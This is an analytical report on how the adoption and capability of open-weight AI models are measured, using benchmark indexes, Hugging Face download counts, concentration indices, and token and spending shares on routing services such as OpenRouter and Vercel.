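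Market behaviour is another source of weights. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) used weekly OpenRouter data to estimate how demand for a model depends on its capability, price, speed and other features. Its capability scale comes from fitting a statistical model similar to the ECI's to benchmark results from Artificial Analysis. With the other features held fixed, one standard deviation more capability multiplied a model's share of tokens by about fifteen, so the factor doubles about every quarter of a standard deviation. The study does not convert its scale to ECI points, but if a standard deviation were 16 points, the doubling would come every 4 points, as in the fifth column of the table.

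The customers in this study were mostly software developers who can easily switch models, so they probably reward capability more than the average user does. The value of capability also varied by task. In programming, a leading model's share of use halved in nine weeks as better models appeared. Halving took seven months in role-play, and in translation the share did not decline. A factor estimated from all this traffic mostly reflects programming, because programming accounts for half of the classified tokens.

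Prices are a poorer guide. Zhang and colleagues' estimates can be read as a price for capability, but Zhang and colleagues warn that their price coefficient may be biased towards zero, which would make capability look more valuable than it is. Two models with almost the same score can have very different prices. In its own tests in October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $10.04 per task for Claude Opus 5.5, with an index score of 58, and $1.27 for GPT-6.1 Sol, with a score of 55. Weighting by cost would count the first model about eight times as much as the second for 3 extra points. Weighting by price would also count open-weight models for too little, because many companies can host them and competition can push the price down towards the cost of running them.

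There seems to be no established measure of the open share of models weighted by capability. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis typically report score gaps and rankings. Artificial Analysis also plots each model's openness against its intelligence score but does not combine the two into a share. The closest published figures are counts of open or closed models among the top-ranked ones, such as Stanford HAI's finding that six of Arena's top ten models were closed in March 2026, an open share of 40%.

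### The Artificial Analysis ranking from September to December 2026

The open share of the top k models depends heavily on k and on the test. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open-weight, so the open share was 0% of the top four and 50% of the top eight. It was between 40% and 60% of the top ten, depending on the ninth and tenth models. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader.

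On 27 October, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 3 points on the previous version and 12 on the new one, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. At least six closed models ranked above Kimi. Artificial Analysis already classed Kimi as open-weight, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best models that people could download scored 32, which made the gap 26 points. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, that gap fell to 12 points, although no model had improved.

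In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon at the top, both closed and both new since October. Claude Fable 5.2 filled the first three lines of the ranking, at three reasoning settings. Six other closed models were already ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, so the top eight models were all closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 46 in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, far ahead of Tencent's Hy4 at 35 and a DeepSeek model at 33.

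The order at the top was the same in December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323. The 31-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot be compared with the 12-point gap on the Intelligence Index, which uses different units.

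The fall in the open share of the top eight from 50% to 0% therefore reflects a change of test as well as new closed models. In version 5, 60% of the index comes from evaluations with private questions or answers, and developers cannot tune their models to tests they have not seen. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks. If so, the earlier 3-point gap understated the difference in capability. But Artificial Analysis also added a demanding test of scientific work on which open-weight models do badly, and the totals alone are not enough to separate the effect of private testing from that of the new subject matter.

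### Uncertain scores

Epoch AI publishes a range with each ECI score. Kimi K2.6's range is 148.44 to 159.28, and GPT-5.5's is 155.43 to 165.84. The ranges overlap, even though GPT-5.5's best estimate is more than 6 points higher. A weighted share that uses only the best estimates does not reflect this uncertainty. If Kimi K2.6's score were at the top of its range and all other scores stayed the same, the open share of points above 150 would rise from 4.0% to 19.6%.

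That probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because errors in two models' scores are partly correlated. To account for this, Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times, refits the index each time, and compares models within the same refit. The average gap between the best closed and open-weight models from January to May 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That interval is much narrower than the range for a single model, partly because it averages over many days.

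A model's score can change even if the model doesn't. Epoch AI fits the index to all the data at once, so a new result for one model may slightly alter the scores of others. Its tables have listed GPT-5 nano at both 138.81 and 140.95. In November 2026, a change to a Bayesian method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A 1-point drop would remove most of Kimi K2.6's 1.60-point margin above 150.

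The new method can also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. An analyst could use such probabilities to count models near a threshold fractionally. A model with a 30% chance of being above the threshold would count as 0.3 instead of 0, so small revisions to the estimates would change the share only slightly.

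A model's score also depends on its reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at the maximum setting and 35 at the lowest, which cost a tenth as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Rankings normally use a model's best setting, which is appropriate for measuring what is possible, but customers who choose a cheaper setting get weaker performance than the ranking suggests.

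### Strengths that vary by domain

A single index is based on the assumption that one number captures everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but make it for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* refits the data with four abilities for each model, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, which a single scale of difficulty cannot represent.

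Open-weight models are especially uneven across tasks. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered a ranking of front-end coding (building websites and user interfaces) in first place and led six of its seven categories. But on a test of professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points, which means Fable's work would win about 63% of comparisons between the two. Mozilla notes that most of these results come from the companies that sell the models, so they deserve less trust than the October results from Artificial Analysis, which show the same unevenness.

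| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Below 67% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% |
| Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt v2) | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% |
| Scientific work in a command line (Terminal-Bench-Science) | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |

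Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the first test but scores little more than half as much as the best closed model on the last, although both involve working in a command line. The Intelligence Index gives a quarter of its weight each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability, which is also a judgement. An index that gave science more weight would place open-weight models even lower, and one based only on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would place an open-weight model first.

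Analysts interested in a particular use can apply any of the weighting rules to scores for that domain. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, all scaled to match the general index, so a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general score of 160 would be expected to. To receive a domain score, a model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain, because results near either end reveal little about its ability. Some models with a general score don't meet this requirement, so a share calculated within one domain may cover fewer models.

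## Measuring use by downloads

Capability scores don't show how many people have chosen a model. Adoption of open-weight models is usually measured by downloads from Hugging Face. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, August 2026) reported that Alibaba had "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model" by this measure. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face's figures for 2026 were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta.

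The ranking left out every closed model, because nobody can download one. The open share of downloads is therefore close to 100% whatever models people use, as is the open share of models on Hugging Face. Downloads can show who leads among open-weight models, but not how those models compare with closed ones.

Even among open-weight models, download figures vary by source. Alibaba's 3 billion came from a company statement. *State of Open Models in 2026*, an article by the analyst firm theCUBE Research that draws on Hugging Face data, put Alibaba's Qwen family at about 2 billion over seven months. Alibaba's lead over Google is about sevenfold using the company's figure and fivefold using theCUBE's.

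### What counts as a download

A model on Hugging Face can consist of dozens of files, so the site counts only requests for certain "query files", according to its *Models Download Stats*. By default, this means a small settings file called config.json. Requests for the file's details count even if the file itself is not downloaded, so a program that checks whether its copy of a model is up to date can add to the total.

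Hugging Face can count one person's download several times or miss it entirely. It counts every file separately in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. Someone who copies a repository with ten compressed versions of a model therefore adds ten downloads, although Hugging Face notes that most people take only one version. Someone who fetches the weights but no query file, the type of file Hugging Face uses to count downloads, adds none. Hugging Face may also revise past figures, since users in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* reported all-time totals that fell from one day to the next.

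Automated downloads are a larger source of error. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) points out that vLLM, a program for running models, downloads Meta's small OPT-125M model whenever its developers' automatic tests run. These downloads make the model look popular, though few people use it for anything but testing.

Other practices lower the count. A company can download a model once and use that copy to answer millions of customers' requests. Lambert and Brand (2026) add in *The ATOM Report* that cloud services often store their own copies and that people also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Download counts also don't distinguish a student who tried a model and deleted it from a business that depends on it.

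### How Longpre and colleagues cleaned the record

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The data cover 2.2 billion downloads, after several steps to remove activity that doesn't reflect real use.

Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user, per model, per day. The public totals have no such limit, and Hugging Face warns that they "are not deduplicated by user". The difference can be large. According to theCUBE Research, one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, not far short of Longpre and colleagues' total for the whole site over five years. The limit does not remove all automated use, because a script that runs every day still adds 365 downloads a year.

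Next, they dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads, most of which had probably never had users beyond their developers. This left only 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models, but those had 97.6% of all downloads.

For most of their results, Longpre and colleagues also count a download only if it took place within a year of the model's creation. Otherwise old models would dominate the ranking, because software that nobody has updated keeps downloading them. None of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, according to theCUBE Research, which treats this as evidence of real adoption because developers have built the older models into working products. Longpre and colleagues treat most such downloads as noise. Each view is probably right about some of them. A search tool that loads all-MiniLM-L6-v2 every time it starts is really using the model, while a routine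 software test that loads OPT-125M is not, and the logs record both in the same way. The one-year window helps show which models developers are choosing now, but it would understate how much existing software depends on older ones.

The last choice is who gets the credit when someone downloads a derivative model. Longpre and colleagues credit the account that uploaded it in some analyses and the developer of the original model in others. For the second method, they trace each derivative back through its parents until they reach a model with no known parent, so Meta gets the credit when someone downloads a compressed copy of a fine-tuned Llama. A revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* explains that if a derivative lists several parents, only the first counts, and if it lists none, the uploader keeps the credit. The method therefore gives original developers too little credit when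 uploaders don't document their sources.

The researchers hired annotators to collect details that Hugging Face doesn't record reliably, such as whether a developer disclosed its training data. The annotators examined the 200 most downloaded models from each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the sample contained 2,875 models, which had 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026), a report on the state of open-source AI, attributes the same 49.6% to just 200 models. That is probably a misreading of the sample, and it would make downloads look much more concentrated than they are.

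### Measuring concentration

Economists have standard ways to describe how unevenly a market is divided, and Longpre and colleagues apply two of them to downloads. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

Here sᵢ is developer i's share of downloads, written as a fraction. The index is 1 if one developer has every download and close to 0 if thousands have equal shares. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones.

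The Gini coefficient compares every developer with every other. For n developers whose shares add up to 1, it is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / 2n

It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one of many developers has everything.

| Invented market | Shares | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal developers | 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |
| Four unequal developers | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 0.365 | 0.375 |
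| The same four, plus six with almost no downloads | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5%, and six near 0% | 0.365 | 0.75 |

The HHI in the second row is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.365. Adding six developers whose models hardly anyone uses leaves it unchanged but doubles the Gini coefficient. Dropping models with fewer than 200 downloads therefore barely affects the HHI but can lower the Gini coefficient substantially. A Gini coefficient means little unless the analyst says which models it includes. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found a value of about 0.78 among the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026. Including the millions of other models on the site would bring it close to 1, even though the leading models' downloads would be the same.

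### From US companies to independent and Chinese developers

Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads, and the United States had more than 60%. Longpre and colleagues put the HHI in 2021 at around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but they have probably swapped the two. An HHI cannot exceed the largest share, so 0.6 for developers would mean one company had at least 60% of downloads, while the top three together had at most 60%.

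The market then became much less concentrated. The release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in 2022 led thousands of people to publish versions that drew in particular styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than 50%. Among the models the annotators examined, companies' share fell from 69.2% in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while unaffiliated individual users' share rose from 16.5% to 38.7%.

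Chinese companies' share of downloads grew quickly towards the end of the period. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek's and Qwen's own accounts together had about 14%, and concentration began to rise again. The revised paper repeats the analysis with a six-month window and with no window. In both cases concentration falls and then rises again in 2025, though without a window the older American models have much larger shares.

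To protect privacy, the researchers did not assign countries to individual users, who accounted for 33.8% of downloads of recent models. They put organisations that exist mainly online, which accounted for 23.8%, in a separate category. Some of the apparent American decline must be a shift from American companies to individuals, many of whom may live in the United States. The dataset excludes models that their owners had deleted or made private before the researchers collected the data.

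### The decline in training-data disclosure

Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads in the annotated sample went to models whose training data was disclosed and publicly available. That share fell to 58.5% in 2023, 53.5% in 2024 and 39.8% in 2025 (Longpre and colleagues give the 2025 figure as 39% in their text). Over the same period, the share going to models with no information about their data rose from 9.8% to 43.1%. Most of the remaining downloads went to models that disclosed only general information about their data.

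Longpre and colleagues describe 2025 as the first year in which downloads of open-weight models without disclosed training data overtook those of truly open-source models. This is slightly overstated, because under the Open Source Initiative's definition, public training data is not enough to make a model open source and is not always required. The revised paper makes the narrower claim that downloads of models failing the definition's data requirement overtook those of models meeting it.

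Part of the fall comes from a change in what people download. Models that classify text or convert it into numbers for searching made up 75.2% of downloads up to 2022 and 22.9% in 2025. Many of these were research models such as Google's BERT, whose training data is public. The overall share would have fallen even if companies had disclosed as much as before about each kind of model.

The annotators judged a derivative only on the data that its maker added. A fine-tuned version of BERT therefore counts as undisclosed if its maker did not describe the extra data, even though BERT's own data is public. Compressed copies, which rose from almost none of the downloads to 12.2%, could also count as undisclosed even if their makers did no further training. But a fine-tuned version of a model with secret training data counts as disclosed if the added data is public, which makes the ecosystem look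 more transparent than it is. The fall is large enough that these rules probably don't explain all of it, but the precise percentages depend on them.

### The ATOM Report

Lambert and Brand ask the narrower question of who makes the leading open-weight language models. They track about 1,500 models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and models that only convert text into numbers. Hugging Face gave them monthly data for six major developers from November 2023 to July 2025, and since then they have recorded the site's totals daily.

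Unusual spikes were removed from the earlier data with a rule based on the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of a model's daily totals. If that middle half runs from 8,000 to 12,000 downloads, the range is 4,000, and the usual form of the rule would flag any day above 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000 downloads.

| Developers | Total downloads by March 2026 | Share | Growth since March 2025 |
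|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.15 billion | 56% | 11.9-fold |
| United States | 723 million | 35% | 4.1-fold |
| Europe | 163 million | 8% | 2.5-fold |

The regional figures add up to 2.04 billion downloads, but elsewhere Lambert and Brand give a total of over 3 billion without explaining the difference. Qwen had 942 million, or about four-fifths of China's total, while Meta's Llama had 476 million. The country comparison is therefore largely a comparison between two companies. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025, and in February 2026 it had more than twice as many downloads as the next eight major developers combined.

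China's download total passed that of the United States in late July 2025, and its lead grew from 23 million in August to 428 million the following March. Almost all of this lead comes from data after July 2025, from which Lambert and Brand did not remove spikes, so automated traffic may have inflated it. Automated traffic is unlikely to explain all of the lead, because the share of new derivatives based on Chinese models also rose, from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, and OpenRouter's token data moved in the same direction.

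Small models get far more downloads than large ones, so Lambert and Brand also calculate a Relative Adoption Metric (RAM), which compares each model with others of similar size:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads of model m in the first t days after its release. C₁₀ is the number that the tenth-ranked model in m's size class, b, had at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after seven days. C₁₀ for its class at that age was about 24,000, so its score, D/C₁₀, was about 7.

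American developers do better after the adjustment. By May 2026, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, less than a fifth as many as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the most downloaded language model in the dataset. But it had about six times as many as the next model of its size, and its RAM score was about 20 six months after release. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, another large American model, scored about 19 after two weeks. Some Chinese models also scored well, including GLM-5, which reached 20 after a month in the largest size class. RAM measures a model against others of its size, so a model with few serious competitors may score high with fairly few users.

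### The size of downloaded models

The average downloaded model grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. The median, which half of downloads fall below, rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few enormous models pulled up the average but had little effect on the typical download. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters. If one download in a hundred were of Kimi K2 and the rest were of models with 400 million, the average would be about 10.4 billion and the median would still be 400 million.

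More recent figures also show that small models get most downloads. theCUBE Research reports that, among models that state their size, those with fewer than a billion parameters have had 83% of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion have had about 1%. In 2026, models with more than 70 billion parameters had 3% of downloads. Most people and companies do not have the hardware to run models that large.

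This result also depends on which models are counted. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 and similar models, which convert text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning, are tiny and very widely used. Lambert and Brand leave them out, and in their data about 75% of downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Language models with 7–9 billion parameters are the largest group, with about a third of the total.

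Small models also get more total downloads because there are more of them and because software tests tend to use them, as they load quickly. Hugging Face used Lambert and Brand's data to compare the ten most popular models in each size class. Among these, the typical model with 1–9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

Each developer's share of downloads depends on model size. Qwen has 44% of downloads among language models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has 47% among those with 250 billion or more. Most downloads are of small models, so a total across all sizes will put Qwen far ahead. A policymaker interested in the most capable open-weight models would learn more from the figures for the largest class.

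### How the rules change the ranking

China's share of downloads depends heavily on which models are counted. The figures below come from Hugging Face's records. The third row gives the shares from the second row, recalculated without individual users and online organisations.

| Downloads included | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All models, June 2020 to August 2025, in their first year | 6.3% | 27.5% |
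| Only models created between August 2024 and August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| The same models, without uploaders that have no country | 40% | 37% |
| Lambert and Brand's language models, to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

The 40% in the third row is close to Hugging Face's figure of 41% for Chinese models over the past year, though Hugging Face doesn't describe its method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the public dashboard that accompanies Longpre and colleagues' paper and found that Chinese models had more than 45% of downloads among recently uploaded models. Respectable sources give China's share of open-model downloads as 17%, 41% and 56%.

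In the second row, China leads the United States by only 1.3 percentage points, and a different rule for crediting derivatives could reverse that order. The most popular account in that period was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It publishes compressed copies of other developers' models for people to run at home, and Longpre and colleagues class it as an online organisation with no country. Crediting the original developers would move these downloads to the countries the models came from. If 60% were copies of American models and 40% of Chinese ones, the American share would rise to 25.6% and the Chinese share to 23.7%. With the proportions reversed, China would lead by 4.6 points.

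Changing how downloads are counted can add companies to the rankings or remove them. Google has the largest share of downloads for the full period, 6.5%, but isn't among the top ten developers of recent models when credit goes to the uploader. A repackaged copy of Wan 2.1, a Chinese video model, had 1.2% of recent downloads. One rule credits those downloads to Comfy, the company that repackaged the model, and the other credits them to Wan's developer.

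Counts of derivatives vary just as much. In its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. Rai gives Alibaba's figure of more than 300,000 for Qwen. The third-largest source in Hugging Face's count was Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and adapted models, many of them based on Qwen. Tracing those models back to their origins would widen Qwen's lead over Google.

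## Measuring use by tokens, surveys and revenue

Download counts leave out closed models, so analysts measure the use of open and closed models together by counting tokens processed, adding up customer spending, or surveying developers. These methods give widely different results. In November 2026, open-weight models processed about three-quarters of the tokens on OpenRouter but accounted for only about a quarter of the spending. OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's AI traffic.

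### What a routing service records

A routing service connects software developers to many models through one API. The developer names a model in each request, the router forwards the request to a company that runs that model, and the developer pays a single bill. Switching models can take one line of code. OpenRouter, the largest router, had more than 4 million developers and 500 models in November 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Many of its customers are companies or AI applications.

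A router handles traffic to both open and closed models, so its data can be used to compare them in the same unit. OpenAI sees only traffic to its own models, and a company that hosts open-weight models sees only traffic to those.

Most AI use never passes through a router, though. A person with a ChatGPT subscription sends messages straight to OpenAI. A large company worried about security often contracts with a closed developer and connects to it directly. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines sends its text to no outside company. Subscriptions and direct contracts are mostly closed use, while self-hosting is open use, so router data leave out some of both open and closed use.

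Nagle and Yue think OpenRouter's customers lean towards open models, because they chose a service designed for trying alternatives. Its traffic may therefore somewhat overstate open models' share of hosted traffic. But it may understate their total use, because many of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' logs are of small or compressed models that people can run at home. OpenRouter records almost none of that use, so its traffic is a poor guide to what people do with open models.

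OpenRouter's earlier study, *State of AI*, called the company's traffic "a representative cross-section" of how developers and end-users use models. The notes to its *AI Model Rankings* (2026) are more cautious, warning that the rankings do not describe the whole market and leave out requests that customers keep private. Models also divide text differently, so the same page counts as 30% more use if a model splits it into 1,300 tokens instead of 1,000.

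### The open share of tokens in 2026

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 73% in the week of 9 November 2026, and to 78% two weeks later, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Over the same year, weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion.

On 2 June, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz put the open share at 69.1% and the closed share at 30.9% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026). He calculated these as shares of "named" tokens, meaning tokens attributed to a particular model in the data. OpenRouter's public chart groups models outside the top ten as "Others", so the 69.1% probably leaves out many less popular models. If those models had 40% of all tokens and half of that was open, the open share of all tokens would be about 61%. The June figure is therefore not directly comparable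 with OpenRouter's own series.

Mozilla counted eight open-weight models in the top ten for August, and OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* had the same number in the top ten for the thirty days to 7 December. The only closed models in the later list were GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. The open-weight models made up 80% of that list but processed 90% of its tokens (566 trillion of 631 trillion). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 alone processed 326 trillion, more than the other nine models combined. Without it, the open share of tokens would be 79%.

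Agents account for most of the growth. An agent is a program that calls a model many times to finish one task, and it usually sends the model all the earlier instructions, files and results at each step. If a task takes 50 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 50,000 at the last. It reads 1,275,000 tokens in total, only 50,000 of them new. OpenRouter estimates that agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, while making only 21% of requests. Shares of tokens therefore depend heavily on which models people choose for agents.

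This re-reading has less effect on a count of requests. Mozilla reports that Google received the most requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August 2026. Long requests therefore can't be the only reason for DeepSeek's lead.

### Why open models earn less than their share of tokens

Nagle and Yue collected daily figures on tokens and prices for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, and used links to Hugging Face to identify the open ones. To estimate revenue, they multiplied the tokens in prompts and answers by their separate prices, using the lowest price when several hosts offered the same model. On average, open models accounted for 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue. In the week of 14 September, closed models from the leading developers brought in $4.2 million, including $2.7 million from Anthropic's, while open models brought in $142,000.

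Price explains nearly all of this difference. If s is the open share of tokens and p is the average price of an open-model token divided by that of a closed-model token, then:

open share of revenue = s × p / (s × p + 1 − s)

In Nagle and Yue's data, the price ratio p was 0.1566, so open-model tokens cost about a sixth as much as closed-model tokens. Open models had 20.67% of tokens, so the formula gives them a revenue share of 0.2067 × 0.1566 / (0.2067 × 0.1566 + 0.7933), or 3.9%, close to the measured 4.18%. At that price ratio, open models would need 86% of tokens to earn half of the revenue.

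The same pattern appears on a second router, AI Gateway, owned by Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), the July figures from its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). The last column of the table gives p, calculated from the formula.

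| Source | Router and period | Open share of tokens | Open share of spending | Price of an open-model token as a share of a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | 20.7% | 4.2% | 17% |
| Vercel | AI Gateway, June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% | Under 10% |
| Vercel | AI Gateway, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | 17% |
| Vaughan-Nichols | AI Gateway, August 2026 | 56% | 14% | 13% |
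| OpenRouter | OpenRouter, November 2026 | 73–78% | Just over 25% | 10–13% |

Vercel's figures are rough. Its open share counts only DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, so it leaves out open-weight models from Alibaba, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, regardless of what the customer paid.

Open-weight models are cheaper partly because their hosts compete. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training. Spending depends on the type of token as well as the model. On OpenRouter, an output token costs on average 28 times as much as a cached input token, which is text the host has kept from an earlier step. Because agents re-read so much text, they sent 79% of tokens in November but accounted for 54% of spending.

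Customers also choose different models for different jobs. On Vercel's gateway in July, Anthropic accounted for 65% of spending but 30% of tokens. DeepSeek became the second-largest developer by tokens but gained little spending. Almost all of the rise in open models' share of spending came from Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models and did more of the demanding agent work.

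Shares of spending can make a successful open model look unimportant. If a company moves a job from a closed model to an open one at a sixth of the price, its spending on that job falls by five-sixths, although the company still gets the work done. Spending is a better guide to who can pay for the next generation of models, but it is imperfect because the money customers spend on an open-weight model often goes to an independent host rather than to the developer.

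Nagle and Yue argued that customers were making too little use of open models. They looked for closed models that cost more and scored lower on benchmarks than an available open model, and calculated that moving those models' customers to the open one would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Scaling this up to the whole market, they estimated a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025. The estimate assumes that customers elsewhere choose models as OpenRouter's customers do. It also treats benchmark scores as a fair measure of what customers get, although they acknowledge that trust, switching costs and reluctance to use foreign models may also matter.

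The open share of tokens has more than tripled since then. That could be because customers had been overlooking good models, but OpenRouter attributes the rise to open-weight models becoming good enough for agents during 2026. If so, many customers in 2025 may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, and the estimate of $24.8 billion was too high.

### From one router to the whole market

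To estimate the open share of all AI traffic, an analyst has to combine the router's share with an assumption about everything else:

total open share = ρ × s_r + (1 − ρ) × s_o

Here ρ is the router's share of all tokens, s_r is the open share on the router, and s_o is the open share everywhere else.

Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter at just under 1% of the market in 2025, and its share has probably grown since. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimated in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that its revenue in July 2026 was $140 million a year. That revenue came from a fee of about 5%, so customers were spending about $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Anthropic alone has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since May 2025. Spending through OpenRouter is about 4% of that sum, so its share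 of the whole market must be smaller. Its share of tokens could be larger, because its tokens are cheap.

Suppose OpenRouter handles 4% of all tokens, 78% of those go to open models, and open models handle 10% of tokens elsewhere. The total open share is then 0.04 × 0.78 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 12.7%. The table varies the two uncertain numbers.

| OpenRouter's part of all tokens | No open use elsewhere | 10% open elsewhere | 30% open elsewhere |
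|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 10.7% | 30.5% |
| 4% | 3.1% | 12.7% | 31.9% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 16.8% | 34.8% |

The total open share of tokens depends almost entirely on the open share outside OpenRouter. If OpenRouter handles 4% of all tokens, the rise in its open share from 31% to 78% adds less than 2 percentage points to the total.

Open models certainly see substantial use outside OpenRouter. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. That implies about 20 trillion a day for OpenAI. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by November Fireworks was serving more than 40 trillion a day on customers' own adapted models alone. That part of its business is larger than all of OpenRouter, which processes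 250 trillion tokens a week, or about 36 trillion a day.

But the comparison with OpenAI overstates the relative use of open models. The OpenAI figure is months older and covers only the API, not the ChatGPT subscriptions that make up much of the company's traffic. The comparison also leaves out Anthropic and Google. Amazon and Microsoft host both open and closed models, and Lambert has not seen either company publish how use divides between them. He calls the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". Tunguz, too, wrote alongside his 69.1% figure that open models were still a fraction of overall AI use.

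### OpenRouter as an early signal

OpenRouter's data may show the direction of change in use better than the level of use. The data come out daily, and OpenRouter's customers can respond to a new model or a price cut within days, while a company with a yearly contract and an approved list of suppliers will take much longer.

Vercel's data offer a partial test. In June 2026, open-weight models had 29% of tokens on Vercel's gateway, when their share of named tokens on OpenRouter was already 69.1%. Vercel's figure reached 56% in August and passed 70% by mid-October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). Vercel thus reached roughly the same level about four months after OpenRouter. However, the two companies count open models differently. Vercel's customers can also change models with one line of code, so their behaviour is weak evidence about companies that can't.

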